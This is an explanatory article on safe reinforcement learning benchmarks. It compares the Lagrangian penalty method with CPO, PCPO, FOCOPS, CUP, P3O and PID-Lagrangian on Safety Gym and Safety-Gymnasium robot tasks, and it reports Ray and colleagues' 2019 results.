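# Benchmark studies of Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

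## The constrained learning problem and the benchmark tasks

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some measured harm, such as the number of collisions, under a set limit. The simplest approach, called the Lagrangian method, subtracts a penalty for harm from the agent's reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it while the agent stays below. Since 2017, starting with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), researchers have proposed more elaborate methods and claimed better results for them. The question is whether a simple adjustable penalty, properly tuned, does as well as the methods built to replace it. If it does, some of the reported improvements may have come from comparing a new method with a badly tuned penalty. Much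 of the evidence comes from two collections of simulated robot tasks, Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium.

### Reward, cost and limit

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In these studies it is a neural network that turns sensor readings into a probability distribution over motor commands. An episode is one run of the task from reset to finish. At every step, the simulator outputs a reward for progress on the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the episode cost is the sum of the costs.

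A reinforcement learning problem with such a second signal, and a ceiling on it, is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 OpenAI paper that introduced Safety Gym, proposed the CMDP as the standard formalism for the field. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected episode cost and d for the cost limit. The problem is then to

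maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues combined theirs into one, and one cost is enough for the formulas below.

Ray and colleagues argue for limiting unsafe acts rather than fixing a penalty for each one, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

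Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer. The limit represents that point. Under the CMDP objective, reducing the cost further below the limit therefore does not improve a policy's ranking. With a limit of 25, a policy with a return of 11 and a cost of 24 ranks above one with a return of 10 and a cost of 5.

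Some critics of constrained learning object that a person still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent whose cost is within the limit. This is a fair objection to constrained learning as a general route to safety, but it matters much less when comparing algorithms that all train on the same cost.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, which affects how one reads the published numbers. A policy that has a cost of 50 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half meets a limit of 25 exactly. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as a cap on the probability of a costly episode or on the average over the worst episodes, but their experiments constrain the plain average.

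*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines return and cost as discounted sums, which give later steps less weight, and uses a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a cost of at most 1 per step could never add up to more than 100. But the paper's tables list costs above 900 for unconstrained agents on running tasks, so the reported costs must be undiscounted sums, as they are in Ray and colleagues' paper. "Within the limit" therefore means that the reported average undiscounted episode cost is at or below d.

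### The Lagrangian method and its update

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one. It introduces a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and works on the objective

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

which it maximises over the policy π and minimises over λ ≥ 0.

This problem is equivalent to the constrained one. If a policy's expected cost is above d, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is minimised at λ = 0, where it equals the return. Maximising over policies after this minimisation therefore selects the policy with the highest return among those within the limit.

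No program carries out that inner minimisation exactly. Training alternates between two small steps instead. One step improves the policy on R − λC with λ held still (the term λd does not depend on the policy, so it drops out). The other step moves λ against the slope of L, and since that slope is −(C − d), the plain update is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η (C − d)),

where η is a step size that the researcher chooses and C is now the average episode cost measured in the latest batch of experience.

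Suppose that λ is 1, η is 0.01 and the limit is 25, and that the latest batch has an average cost of 50. This is realistic, since Ji and colleagues' unconstrained agent averages about 48 on one of the easier navigation tasks. The excess is 25, so λ rises by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, to 1.25. A shortcut that gains 1.1 in reward and incurs one unit of cost was worth 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 to the agent before the update, but is worth 1.1 − 1.25 = −0.15 after it. The next policy steps will make the agent less likely to take it.

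If the cost then drops to 35, λ still rises, by 0.1, because the agent is over the limit. It starts to fall only when the cost is below 25. So λ peaks at about the moment the cost crosses the limit, and the heavy penalty can push the cost well below the limit before λ comes down again. This causes the oscillation the method is known for.

With η = 0.1, the same batch would have raised λ from 1 to 3.5, and with η = 0.001 only to 1.025. Ji and colleagues warn that a high rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. Their rate of 0.035 cannot be used in the formula above because they update λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent slopes. Papers that use different optimisers can therefore report the same rate for λ and still adjust it quite differently.

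The update is also noisy because it relies on an average cost estimated from few episodes. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per batch for their simpler robots, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Ji and colleagues used batches of 20,000 steps.

The benchmarks mostly use two standard algorithms to improve the policy. At each update, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) computes the policy change that most raises the estimated objective while keeping the new action probabilities, on average, within a small distance of the old ones. It is a second-order method because it uses curvature as well as gradients. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a first-order method that keeps policy changes small using gradients alone. Its objective offers no further gain once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, 20 per cent in Ji and colleagues' settings, in the direction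 the objective favours. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag replace R with R − λC in these algorithms and also update λ.

### The tasks of Safety Gym

Every Safety Gym task places one of three robots on a cluttered floor, simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. Point moves in a plane and has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to turn or drive. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

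Each robot faces three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, which moves to a new place whenever the robot arrives. In Button, it touches whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a marked circle. The agent earns reward for progress towards the target as well as for reaching it, so it can start learning long before its first success.

The clutter is what generates cost, and its parts behave differently:

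- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive straight through, at a cost for as long as it is inside.
- Vases are light objects that the robot must not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are objects that move about quickly, so the robot has to keep out of their way.
- In Button, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe.

Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements and is used to test ordinary learning. Level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Combining three robots, three tasks and the two constrained levels gives the 18 environments used to compare algorithms.

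The simulator randomises the layout at the start of every episode. An agent therefore cannot memorise a safe path and has to learn to use its sensors, which include a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects of each kind. Results also vary by chance, because some layouts have more hazards in the agent's way than others.

By default, the cost at each step is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise, so a robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 1, not 2. All episodes in Ray and colleagues' experiments last 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25, which allows the robot to be unsafe for an average of 2.5 per cent of the steps. Because the cost measures unsafe steps rather than separate incidents, one slow drive across a hazard can use up as much of the limit as 25 brief knocks.

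Safety Gym defines the cost but leaves the cost limit to the user. Ray and colleagues list a limit of 25 among their experimental settings without deriving it, and Ji and colleagues kept it. This limit is fairly lenient, and a ranking of algorithms at 25 may not hold at 5.

### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

Safety Gym connected to MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a library whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji and colleagues, a group centred on Peking University, rebuilt the tasks for Safety-Gymnasium using MuJoCo's own Python bindings. They kept Point, Car and Doggo and added two robots: Racecar, which steers like a real car, and Ant, which has four legs and eight motors. They also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from shaking. Tasks with the same name therefore differ slightly between the two suites, and their scores cannot be compared directly.

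The new Circle task rewards the robot for moving fast along a circle, but walls cut off part of it, and crossing them incurs a cost of 1 per step. The route that would be best without the constraint crosses the walls on every lap. With Circle, the suite has four navigation tasks, each with five robots and two constrained levels, for a total of 40 combinations.

The six velocity tasks, by contrast, have no obstacles or randomized layouts. Simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid earn reward for running faster and incur a cost of 1 at every step on which their speed exceeds a threshold. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so a good policy runs just under the threshold. According to the project's README, reproduced on the software index page Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*, researchers had used such tasks for years without a common version, with each group building its own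 cost from the simulator's output. The suite also has camera-based and multi-robot tasks, which play little part in the comparison of penalties with other methods.

One change to the cost affects what the limit means. Ji and colleagues object to Safety Gym's 0/1 cost because it doesn't distinguish a nudged vase from one sent flying, or one violation from several at once. They still define the cost as 0 or 1 for Circle and the velocity tasks, so a limit of 25 there means 25 unsafe steps. In the other navigation tasks, given that objection, it is safer to read 25 as an amount of cost than as a count of steps.

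### Task suites and codebases

A task suite supplies the simulated world, and a codebase supplies the algorithms and their default settings. The same algorithm can behave differently in two codebases. OpenAI released the Safety Gym suite and the Safety Starter Agents codebase in November 2019. The Peking University group published Safety-Gymnasium together with the SafePO codebase, and described another codebase, OmniSafe, in Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023). FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) is another codebase, which runs on Safety-Gymnasium and on a separate suite, BulletSafetyGym.

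| Name | Makers | Kind | Date | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | OpenAI | task suite | November 2019 | archived |
| Safety Starter Agents | OpenAI | codebase | November 2019 | archived |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Peking University group | task suite | 2023 | no release since August 2023, as of June 2026 |
| SafePO | Peking University group | codebase | 2023 | unclear |
| OmniSafe | Peking University group | codebase | May 2023 (preprint) | version 0.5.0 was the latest in January 2025; unclear since |
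| FSRL | FSRL developers | codebase | 2022 at the earliest | unclear |

No updates are expected for Safety Gym, according to the copy of its README at Ecosyste.ms. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai* gives the same status for the companion codebase, which also depends on a long-deprecated version of the TensorFlow library. The package tracker Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* dates the newest version of Safety-Gymnasium to 24 August 2023, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* listed no later release as of June 2026. The OmniSafe version number comes from Safety CLI's *Omnisafe*.

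Nine of the ten people who wrote the OmniSafe paper also wrote the Safety-Gymnasium paper, so agreement between the SafePO and OmniSafe codebases is weaker evidence than agreement between codebases from unrelated teams would be.

Similar names can also refer to different algorithms. The algorithm that FSRL lists as PPOLagrangian sets λ with a PID controller, which responds to the present violation, its accumulated past and its rate of change, rather than with the plain update. In SafePO, the PID version is a separate algorithm called CPPO-PID, and PPO-Lag refers only to the version with the plain update.

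## How the competing algorithms enforce the cost limit, and what theory promises

The Lagrangian method raises λ only after a batch exceeds the cost limit. Before each policy update, most competing algorithms estimate the cost the new policy will incur and use that estimate to choose the update.

The prediction relies on advantages. In a given state, an action's reward advantage A_R is the extra return the agent can expect from taking that action once instead of acting as its current policy normally would. The cost advantage A_C is the same quantity for cost. A policy that shifts probability towards actions with a positive A_C will probably cost more. For a current policy π_k and a candidate π, CPO and its successors use the estimate

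C(π) ≈ C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and the average E runs over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the candidate would take there. The formula would be exact if the states came from the candidate, but the agent has not run the candidate yet. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, estimates of this kind match the true quantity in value and slope at the current policy. Further away they can be badly off, so all of these methods also restrict how far the policy moves in one update.

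### CPO and PCPO

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) added the cost estimate to TRPO. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) is at most δ.

Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of parameters is too expensive, so CPO solves a simpler version. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the slope of the reward objective, b the slope of the cost and c = C(π_k) − d the present excess over the limit. CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines and the divergence as a quadratic:

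maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. There is one unknown per network parameter, but the problem has a dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the weights on the conditions. With one cost there are only two weights, and CPO gets them from a formula. If ν is the weight on the cost condition, the resulting step is proportional to

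H⁻¹(g − νb).

TRPO-Lag takes a step proportional to H⁻¹(g − λb), which has the same form as CPO's step. TRPO-Lag carries the weight λ over from the previous update and adjusts it slightly, while CPO computes its weight ν from scratch at each update so that the step just meets the limit. Achiam and colleagues call this the crucial difference between CPO and primal-dual methods, which update a policy and a multiplier side by side and include the Lagrangian method. They claim that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, whereas a primal-dual method is guaranteed to do so only with its final policy.

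If the policy is so far over the cost limit that no allowed step can bring it back under, CPO leaves reward out of the update and takes the step that lowers cost fastest. It also shortens any proposed step until the estimates from the current batch satisfy both conditions.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step on reward alone. If the resulting policy breaks the estimated limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy that meets it, measuring distance either between parameters or by KL divergence. It uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO. Yang and colleagues claim that PCPO needs no line search to shorten the step and no penalty weight to tune, and that it recovers more efficiently from policies over the limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on another constrained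 method, describes it as a drawback that PCPO enforces the limit only after the reward step.

A toy case makes the difference visible. Suppose the policy has only two parameters, H is the identity matrix and a step may have a length of at most 1. Let the reward slope be (1, 1) and the cost slope (1, 0), so that only the first parameter affects cost. The formulas then give these steps:

| Cost minus limit | CPO step | CPO's weight on cost | PCPO step | PCPO's implied weight |
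|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.71) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.58 | (−0.5, 0.71) | 1.71 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | none (recovery) | (−2, 0.71) | 3.83 |

Well below the limit, cost does not affect either method's step. At the limit, CPO uses the whole permitted length on the harmless parameter, while PCPO loses part of its step in the projection and gains less reward. In the last row, a step of length 1 is too short to bring cost back within the limit. CPO takes its recovery step and stays over the limit, while PCPO takes a step more than twice the permitted length. PCPO has no weight for the user to set, but its projection still subtracts a multiple of the cost slope, and that multiple grows with the violation.

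### CPO's bound and its assumptions

Achiam and colleagues also prove that a different update, with a steep penalty on policy change, would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was. Its steps could be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. CPO therefore replaces the penalty with the cap δ and accepts a bounded violation:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The amount by which the new policy can exceed the limit grows with ε and with the square root of the permitted policy change, δ. PCPO has the same bound when the old policy is within the limit. When the old policy is over the limit, Yang and colleagues prove a looser bound, in which δ grows with the square of the violation.

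The bound is very loose at the settings people use. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the added term is about 1,400 × ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so with a limit of 25 the bound rules out nothing once ε passes 0.054. This happens if the new policy's expected future cost differs by about a twentieth of an unsafe step in even one state. The bound also applies to discounted cost, while the benchmarks report undiscounted cost.

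Even this loose bound holds only for an exact solution of the original problem, which CPO does not compute. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) list three sources of error: sampling, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the approximate method for applying H⁻¹, which is needed because H is too large to invert directly. CPO also has to estimate the advantages from the same limited experience.

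Sampling error alone can be large. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average over a batch of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7. A policy with a true cost of 32 will quite often have a measured cost of 25 or less, and CPO will not correct it. The step-shortening search cannot detect this error because it checks the proposed step against the same batch.

The bound also does not apply if the policy is over the limit and no allowed step can bring it back within the limit, and nothing guarantees that an untrained policy starts within it. Achiam and colleagues clearly did not expect the bound to be enough in practice, since they recommend a safety margin and, in most of their experiments, add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

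CPO's guarantee is a reason to expect any violations to be small when its updates are small and accurate, but it doesn't imply that CPO will stay within the cost limit on Safety Gym.

### FOCOPS and CUP

FOCOPS, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, starts from CPO's problem but first solves it over all possible policies, ignoring the fact that the policy has to be a neural network. Without that restriction there is a closed-form answer:

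π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp[(A_R − νA_C) / T] / Z(s).

The temperature T controls how strongly the new policy favours better actions, ν is the weight on cost, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a robot is currently equally likely to take a shortcut, with A_R and A_C both at 0.5, or a detour, with both at −0.5. With T at 1.5, the shortcut's probability under π* is 0.66 if ν is 0, 0.5 if ν is 1 and 0.34 if ν is 2.

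FOCOPS then fits the network to π* by gradient steps, skipping states in which the policy has already moved too far and stopping early if the average change exceeds δ. It needs neither H nor CPO's approximations of reward and cost. Zhang and colleagues claim that this removes two of CPO's three sources of error, leaving only sampling error, and makes the algorithm much simpler. They also extend CPO's bound to FOCOPS, but it applies to π*, not to the network that approximates it.

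In theory, T and ν should come from a dual problem at each update, as in CPO. That problem is too expensive here, so Zhang and colleagues fix T by a hyperparameter search and adjust ν by

new ν = old ν + α (C(π_k) − d),

where α is a step size, and they keep ν between 0 and a chosen maximum. Apart from that maximum, this is the plain Lagrangian update. The policy step is close to a Lagrangian one too: it follows the gradient of an objective that rewards A_R − νA_C and penalises divergence from the old policy. PPO-Lag works on the same difference, with a clipped objective in place of the divergence penalty. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe their approach as primal-dual.

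Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, combine PCPO's two stages with first-order steps. CUP first improves reward, with a penalty on policy change and no regard to cost. It then looks for the policy closest to the result whose estimated cost, plus a margin for policy change, is within the limit. To find it, CUP takes gradient steps on

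divergence from the improved policy + ν (estimated cost − d),

lowering this over the policy and raising it over ν. Yang and colleagues simplify the rule for ν to max(0, ν + η(measured cost − d)), which again is the plain Lagrangian update. In CUP, however, ν weighs cost against distance from the improved policy, not against reward directly.

The CUP paper criticises the Lagrangian method because its intermediate policies may exceed the cost limit. It claims that CUP avoids CPO's approximations and heavy computation with H, and that CUP's theory covers generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard way of blending short-range and long-range estimates of an advantage. FOCOPS already used GAE, but without a proof.

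CUP's bound on violations assumes exact solutions to both stages, which a few gradient steps do not produce. The bound also contains a factor that grows with the number of states whenever the GAE blending parameter is strictly between 0 and 1. A simulated robot has continuous positions and speeds, and therefore infinitely many states, so the bound does not limit violations in these tasks. It may still help in designing the objective, but it gives CUP no safety guarantee beyond PPO-Lag's on these benchmarks.

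### P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind FOCOPS, do without an adjustable multiplier. P3O minimises

−(reward term) + κ · max(0, cost term),

where the cost term is positive when the estimated cost is over the limit. The penalty therefore vanishes below the limit and has a fixed slope κ above it. Both terms use PPO's clipping, which removes the need for an explicit cap on policy change.

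A penalty of this shape is exact, meaning that a finite κ is enough to reproduce the solution of the constrained problem. If each extra unit of cost near the limit brings 2 units of reward, an agent with κ = 1 still gains by exceeding the limit. With κ = 3 it loses, so the best policy sits exactly at the limit, as it would with κ = 30. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, κ must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution. A squared penalty lacks this property because it barely penalizes small violations.

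The proof concerns a problem that uses the new policy's states, which are not available. Using the old policy's states instead causes an error that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to κ. As with any fixed penalty, the right value is hard to know beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ gradually up to a maximum or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed κ works reasonably well across tasks.

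"Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" argues that primal-dual methods are hard to use because the results depend on the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. P3O replaces those two settings with a penalty factor, κ, which the paper describes as easy to tune. This simplifies tuning if a wide range of κ works. In Lagrangian terms, though, P3O weights the cost gradient by either 0 or κ, switching between them as the estimated cost crosses the limit.

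### RCPO and PID-Lagrangian

RCPO and PID-Lagrangian are explicitly Lagrangian, and each changes one part of the scheme. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts the cost penalty from the reward at every step, so the agent receives r − λc and trains a single critic, the network that predicts future returns, on this combined signal. TRPO-Lag, as the benchmark codebases usually implement it, trains separate critics for reward and cost and combines their advantages afterwards.

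With perfect critics, the two approaches would agree, because the value of r − λc equals the value of r minus λ times the value of c. In practice, changing λ makes RCPO's single critic out of date, but not separate reward and cost critics. Tessler and colleagues used a single critic because it let them train on an ordinary discounted penalty even when the actual constraint was on something else, such as an average over time. The update of λ still uses the actual constraint.

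RCPO also leaves open which algorithm improves the policy. Tessler and colleagues used PPO for their robots, and *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) ran RCPO with both PPO and TRPO objectives. So readers can't tell from the name alone whether a benchmark's RCPO is a first-order or a second-order method.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the policy objective and change the rule for λ. They observe that the plain update amounts to the integral part of a PID controller, and they add the proportional and derivative parts. They derive the rule in continuous time. In discrete updates, with e_k as the measured cost minus the limit at update k, it amounts to

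λ_k = max(0, K_P e_k + K_I (e_1 + … + e_k) + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1})).

The user chooses K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 essentially gives the plain update with η = K_I.

In the earlier example, λ starts at 1, the limit is 25, and two successive batches have costs of 50 and 35. The plain update raises λ to 1.25 and then 1.35. A proportional term with K_P = 0.01 adds 0.25 and then 0.10 to these values, so λ is 1.50 and then 1.45. The penalty is stronger from the first batch and starts to ease while the cost is still above the limit, so it is less likely to push the cost far below the limit.

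Stooke and colleagues support this with an analysis that treats learning as an oscillating system, in which the proportional term can only add damping and does not change the final solution. The derivative term adjusts λ ahead of a rise in cost but may cause instability. They claim that their method controls cost better during training with almost no extra complexity. Results elsewhere are mixed, and *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lag on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

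### Convergence of the Lagrangian method

Tessler and colleagues prove that alternating updates of the policy and the multiplier λ converge, with probability 1, to a fixed point. The proof assumes bounded noise, stable iterates, and step sizes that shrink over time, but not so fast that learning stalls. The step size for λ must also become negligible compared with the one for the policy, so that the policy has time to settle before λ changes much.

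The proof that the fixed point is within the limit also assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is within it, meaning that an agent that only reduced its cost could never get stuck above the limit. RCPO needs a similar assumption about its discounted penalty. The result does not guarantee the highest reward, since the fixed point is only a local solution.

The theorem describes only the end of an infinitely long run, and it requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that such a slow multiplier may let many policies break the cost limit before the penalty takes full effect. Suppose the task requires a λ of 2, λ starts at 0, and the unconstrained cost is 50. With η at 0.01 and a limit of 25, each update adds at most 0.25 as long as the cost stays at or below 50, so λ needs at least eight updates to reach 2. At 30 episodes per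 batch, that is 240 episodes, most of which may be over the limit, and the cost can still oscillate afterwards.

Starting with a large λ avoids the early violations, but Achiam and colleagues found that it could substantially reduce reward. They add that the agent may later discover a new behaviour that requires λ to rise faster than the update allows.

Benchmark runs also depart from the theorem's conditions. The proof requires the learning rate for λ to shrink over time, but a constant rate is common in practice. Much as with CPO, the theory explains why the Lagrangian method should work, but the published guarantee does not cover the program that people run.

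### Which comparisons are fair

Each of these algorithms combines a method for weighing cost with a method for limiting each policy change. When two algorithms differ in both methods, comparing them cannot show which difference affected the results.

| Method | Source of the weight on cost | Weight carried over between updates? | Policy step | Lagrangian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | dual problem, solved afresh | no | second-order | TRPO-Lag |
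| PCPO | implied by the projection | no | second-order | TRPO-Lag |
| FOCOPS | measured cost minus limit | yes | first-order | PPO-Lag |
| CUP | measured cost minus limit, for the projection only | yes | first-order | PPO-Lag |
| P3O | 0 or κ, depending on the estimated cost | no | first-order | PPO-Lag |

By this measure, FOCOPS and CUP are closer to PPO-Lag than to CPO, although papers usually list them as alternatives to Lagrangian methods. If FOCOPS outperformed PPO-Lag, that would be evidence for its way of fitting the policy, but not against adjustable multipliers, because FOCOPS also uses one.

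In the original CPO paper, Achiam and colleagues matched their primal-dual baseline to CPO by giving it the same trust-region policy updates. Among the first-order methods, P3O is the closest match for PPO-Lag because its reward term is exactly PPO's. FOCOPS and CUP limit policy change by divergence instead of clipping, which may explain part of any gap between them and PPO-Lag. The least reliable comparison is PPO-Lag against CPO, which appears in many results tables. If PPO-Lag earns more reward there, it may be only because PPO suits the task better than TRPO does.

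## The 2019 Safety Gym experiment

CPO and TRPO-Lag differ mainly in how they set the weight on cost, so running both on the same tasks is a fair way to compare the two ideas. Ray and colleagues did this in 2019 and were surprised that CPO did worse. It finished over the cost limit in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit. Joshua Achiam, one of the 2019 paper's two equal lead authors, was also the first author of the CPO paper, which had reported that CPO did better.

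### Five algorithms in 18 environments

Ray and colleagues ran PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO alongside plain PPO and TRPO, which learned from reward alone. They included the plain versions to show that the tasks are not safe by default. Each algorithm trained in all 18 constrained environments with three seeds, for a total of 270 runs. Each Point or Car run lasted 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 330 policy updates. Each Doggo run lasted 100 million steps in batches of 60,000, or about 1,670 updates.

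The policy and the value estimates came from separate neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm until it performed reasonably, and they warn against taking the results as the best each class can do.

### Three measures and a ranking rule

Before 2019, researchers often judged safety during training by eye. According to Ray and colleagues, researchers did this in several papers, including the CPO paper, by comparing learning curves and preferring methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Ray and colleagues proposed three metrics instead. The first two are the agent's average return and average episode cost at the end of training. The third, the cost rate, is the total cost of the whole run divided by the total number of steps, so it includes costs incurred during learning. With episodes of 1,000 steps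 and a cost limit of 25, a run whose average episode cost equals the limit has a cost rate of 0.025.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is debatable. They prefer the cost rate to a sum of violations because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They also acknowledge that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A bad start can also have little effect on the rate of a long run. For example, a Lagrangian run with an average episode cost of 75 for its first eight updates and exactly 25 for the remaining 325 would have a cost rate of about 0.0262. That is hardly above the 0.025 of a run that stayed at the limit throughout, although the first 240 episodes averaged three times the limit.

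The cost rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument for constraints. The paper argues that reducing cost below the limit brings no useful safety, but a lower cost rate always counts as better.

Returns and costs differ a lot between environments, so Ray and colleagues divide each number by a reference value from unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

- normalised return = return / PPO's return
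- normalised violation = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25)
- normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

Suppose the cost limit is 25, PPO ends with a return of 20, a cost of 65 and a cost rate of 0.06, and a constrained agent ends with 8, 33 and 0.03. The agent's normalised return is 8/20 = 0.4, its violation is (33 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.2 and its normalised cost rate is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. A violation of 1 means the agent exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does, and 0 means it is within the limit.

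The violation formula sets negative values to zero before averaging. If a second seed of the same agent ends with a cost of 17, its violation is 0, and the average violation over the two seeds is 0.1, even though their average cost equals the limit of 25. An algorithm whose average cost equals the limit will therefore always show a small positive violation if its cost varies between runs.

For single training runs, any agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their returns. Between two agents within the limit, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. For averages over many environments, Ray and colleagues relax the rule and ask for a violation of zero "or within noise of zero". They do not define the noise, so the reader has to decide whether a small violation passes.

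### Results over all 18 environments

These are the averages that Ray and colleagues report over all environments and seeds at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

In an environment where PPO's cost is 75, CPO's violation of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 55, and the Lagrangian methods' violations to costs of about 26. Scatter around the limit can produce an excess as small as the Lagrangian methods', but CPO's is far too large for scatter to explain.

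CPO achieved more than twice the return of TRPO-Lag, but the ranking rule does not count this because CPO's cost was well over the limit. Both algorithms are built on TRPO, so plain TRPO is the closest baseline. By the averages in the table, CPO removed about half of TRPO's excess cost and lost a little over a quarter of its return, whereas TRPO-Lag removed nearly all of the excess and lost about 70 per cent of the return. Nobody knows the highest return a policy could achieve within the limit in these environments, so it is impossible to tell how much of TRPO-Lag's loss was necessary. Ray and colleagues conclude that Safety Gym needs stronger or better-tuned algorithms.

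The cost rates are perhaps the most damaging result for CPO. Its main claimed advantage was safety during training, yet over whole training runs the two Lagrangian methods had only about 40 per cent of CPO's normalised cost rate. Long runs make a method whose penalty builds up slowly look better, but they do not explain CPO's own high rate, which resulted from its cost staying high.

Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other here. TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag the slightly lower cost rate.

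### Results by robot and level

| Environments | PPO-Lag return | PPO-Lag violation | TRPO-Lag return | TRPO-Lag violation | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.565 | 0.014 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
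| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.621 | 0.428 |

CPO's violation is larger than either Lagrangian method's in every row. Among the robots, CPO's smallest violation (0.353, on Point) is more than six times the largest Lagrangian violation (0.054, also on Point). About 60 per cent of CPO's overall violation comes from Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

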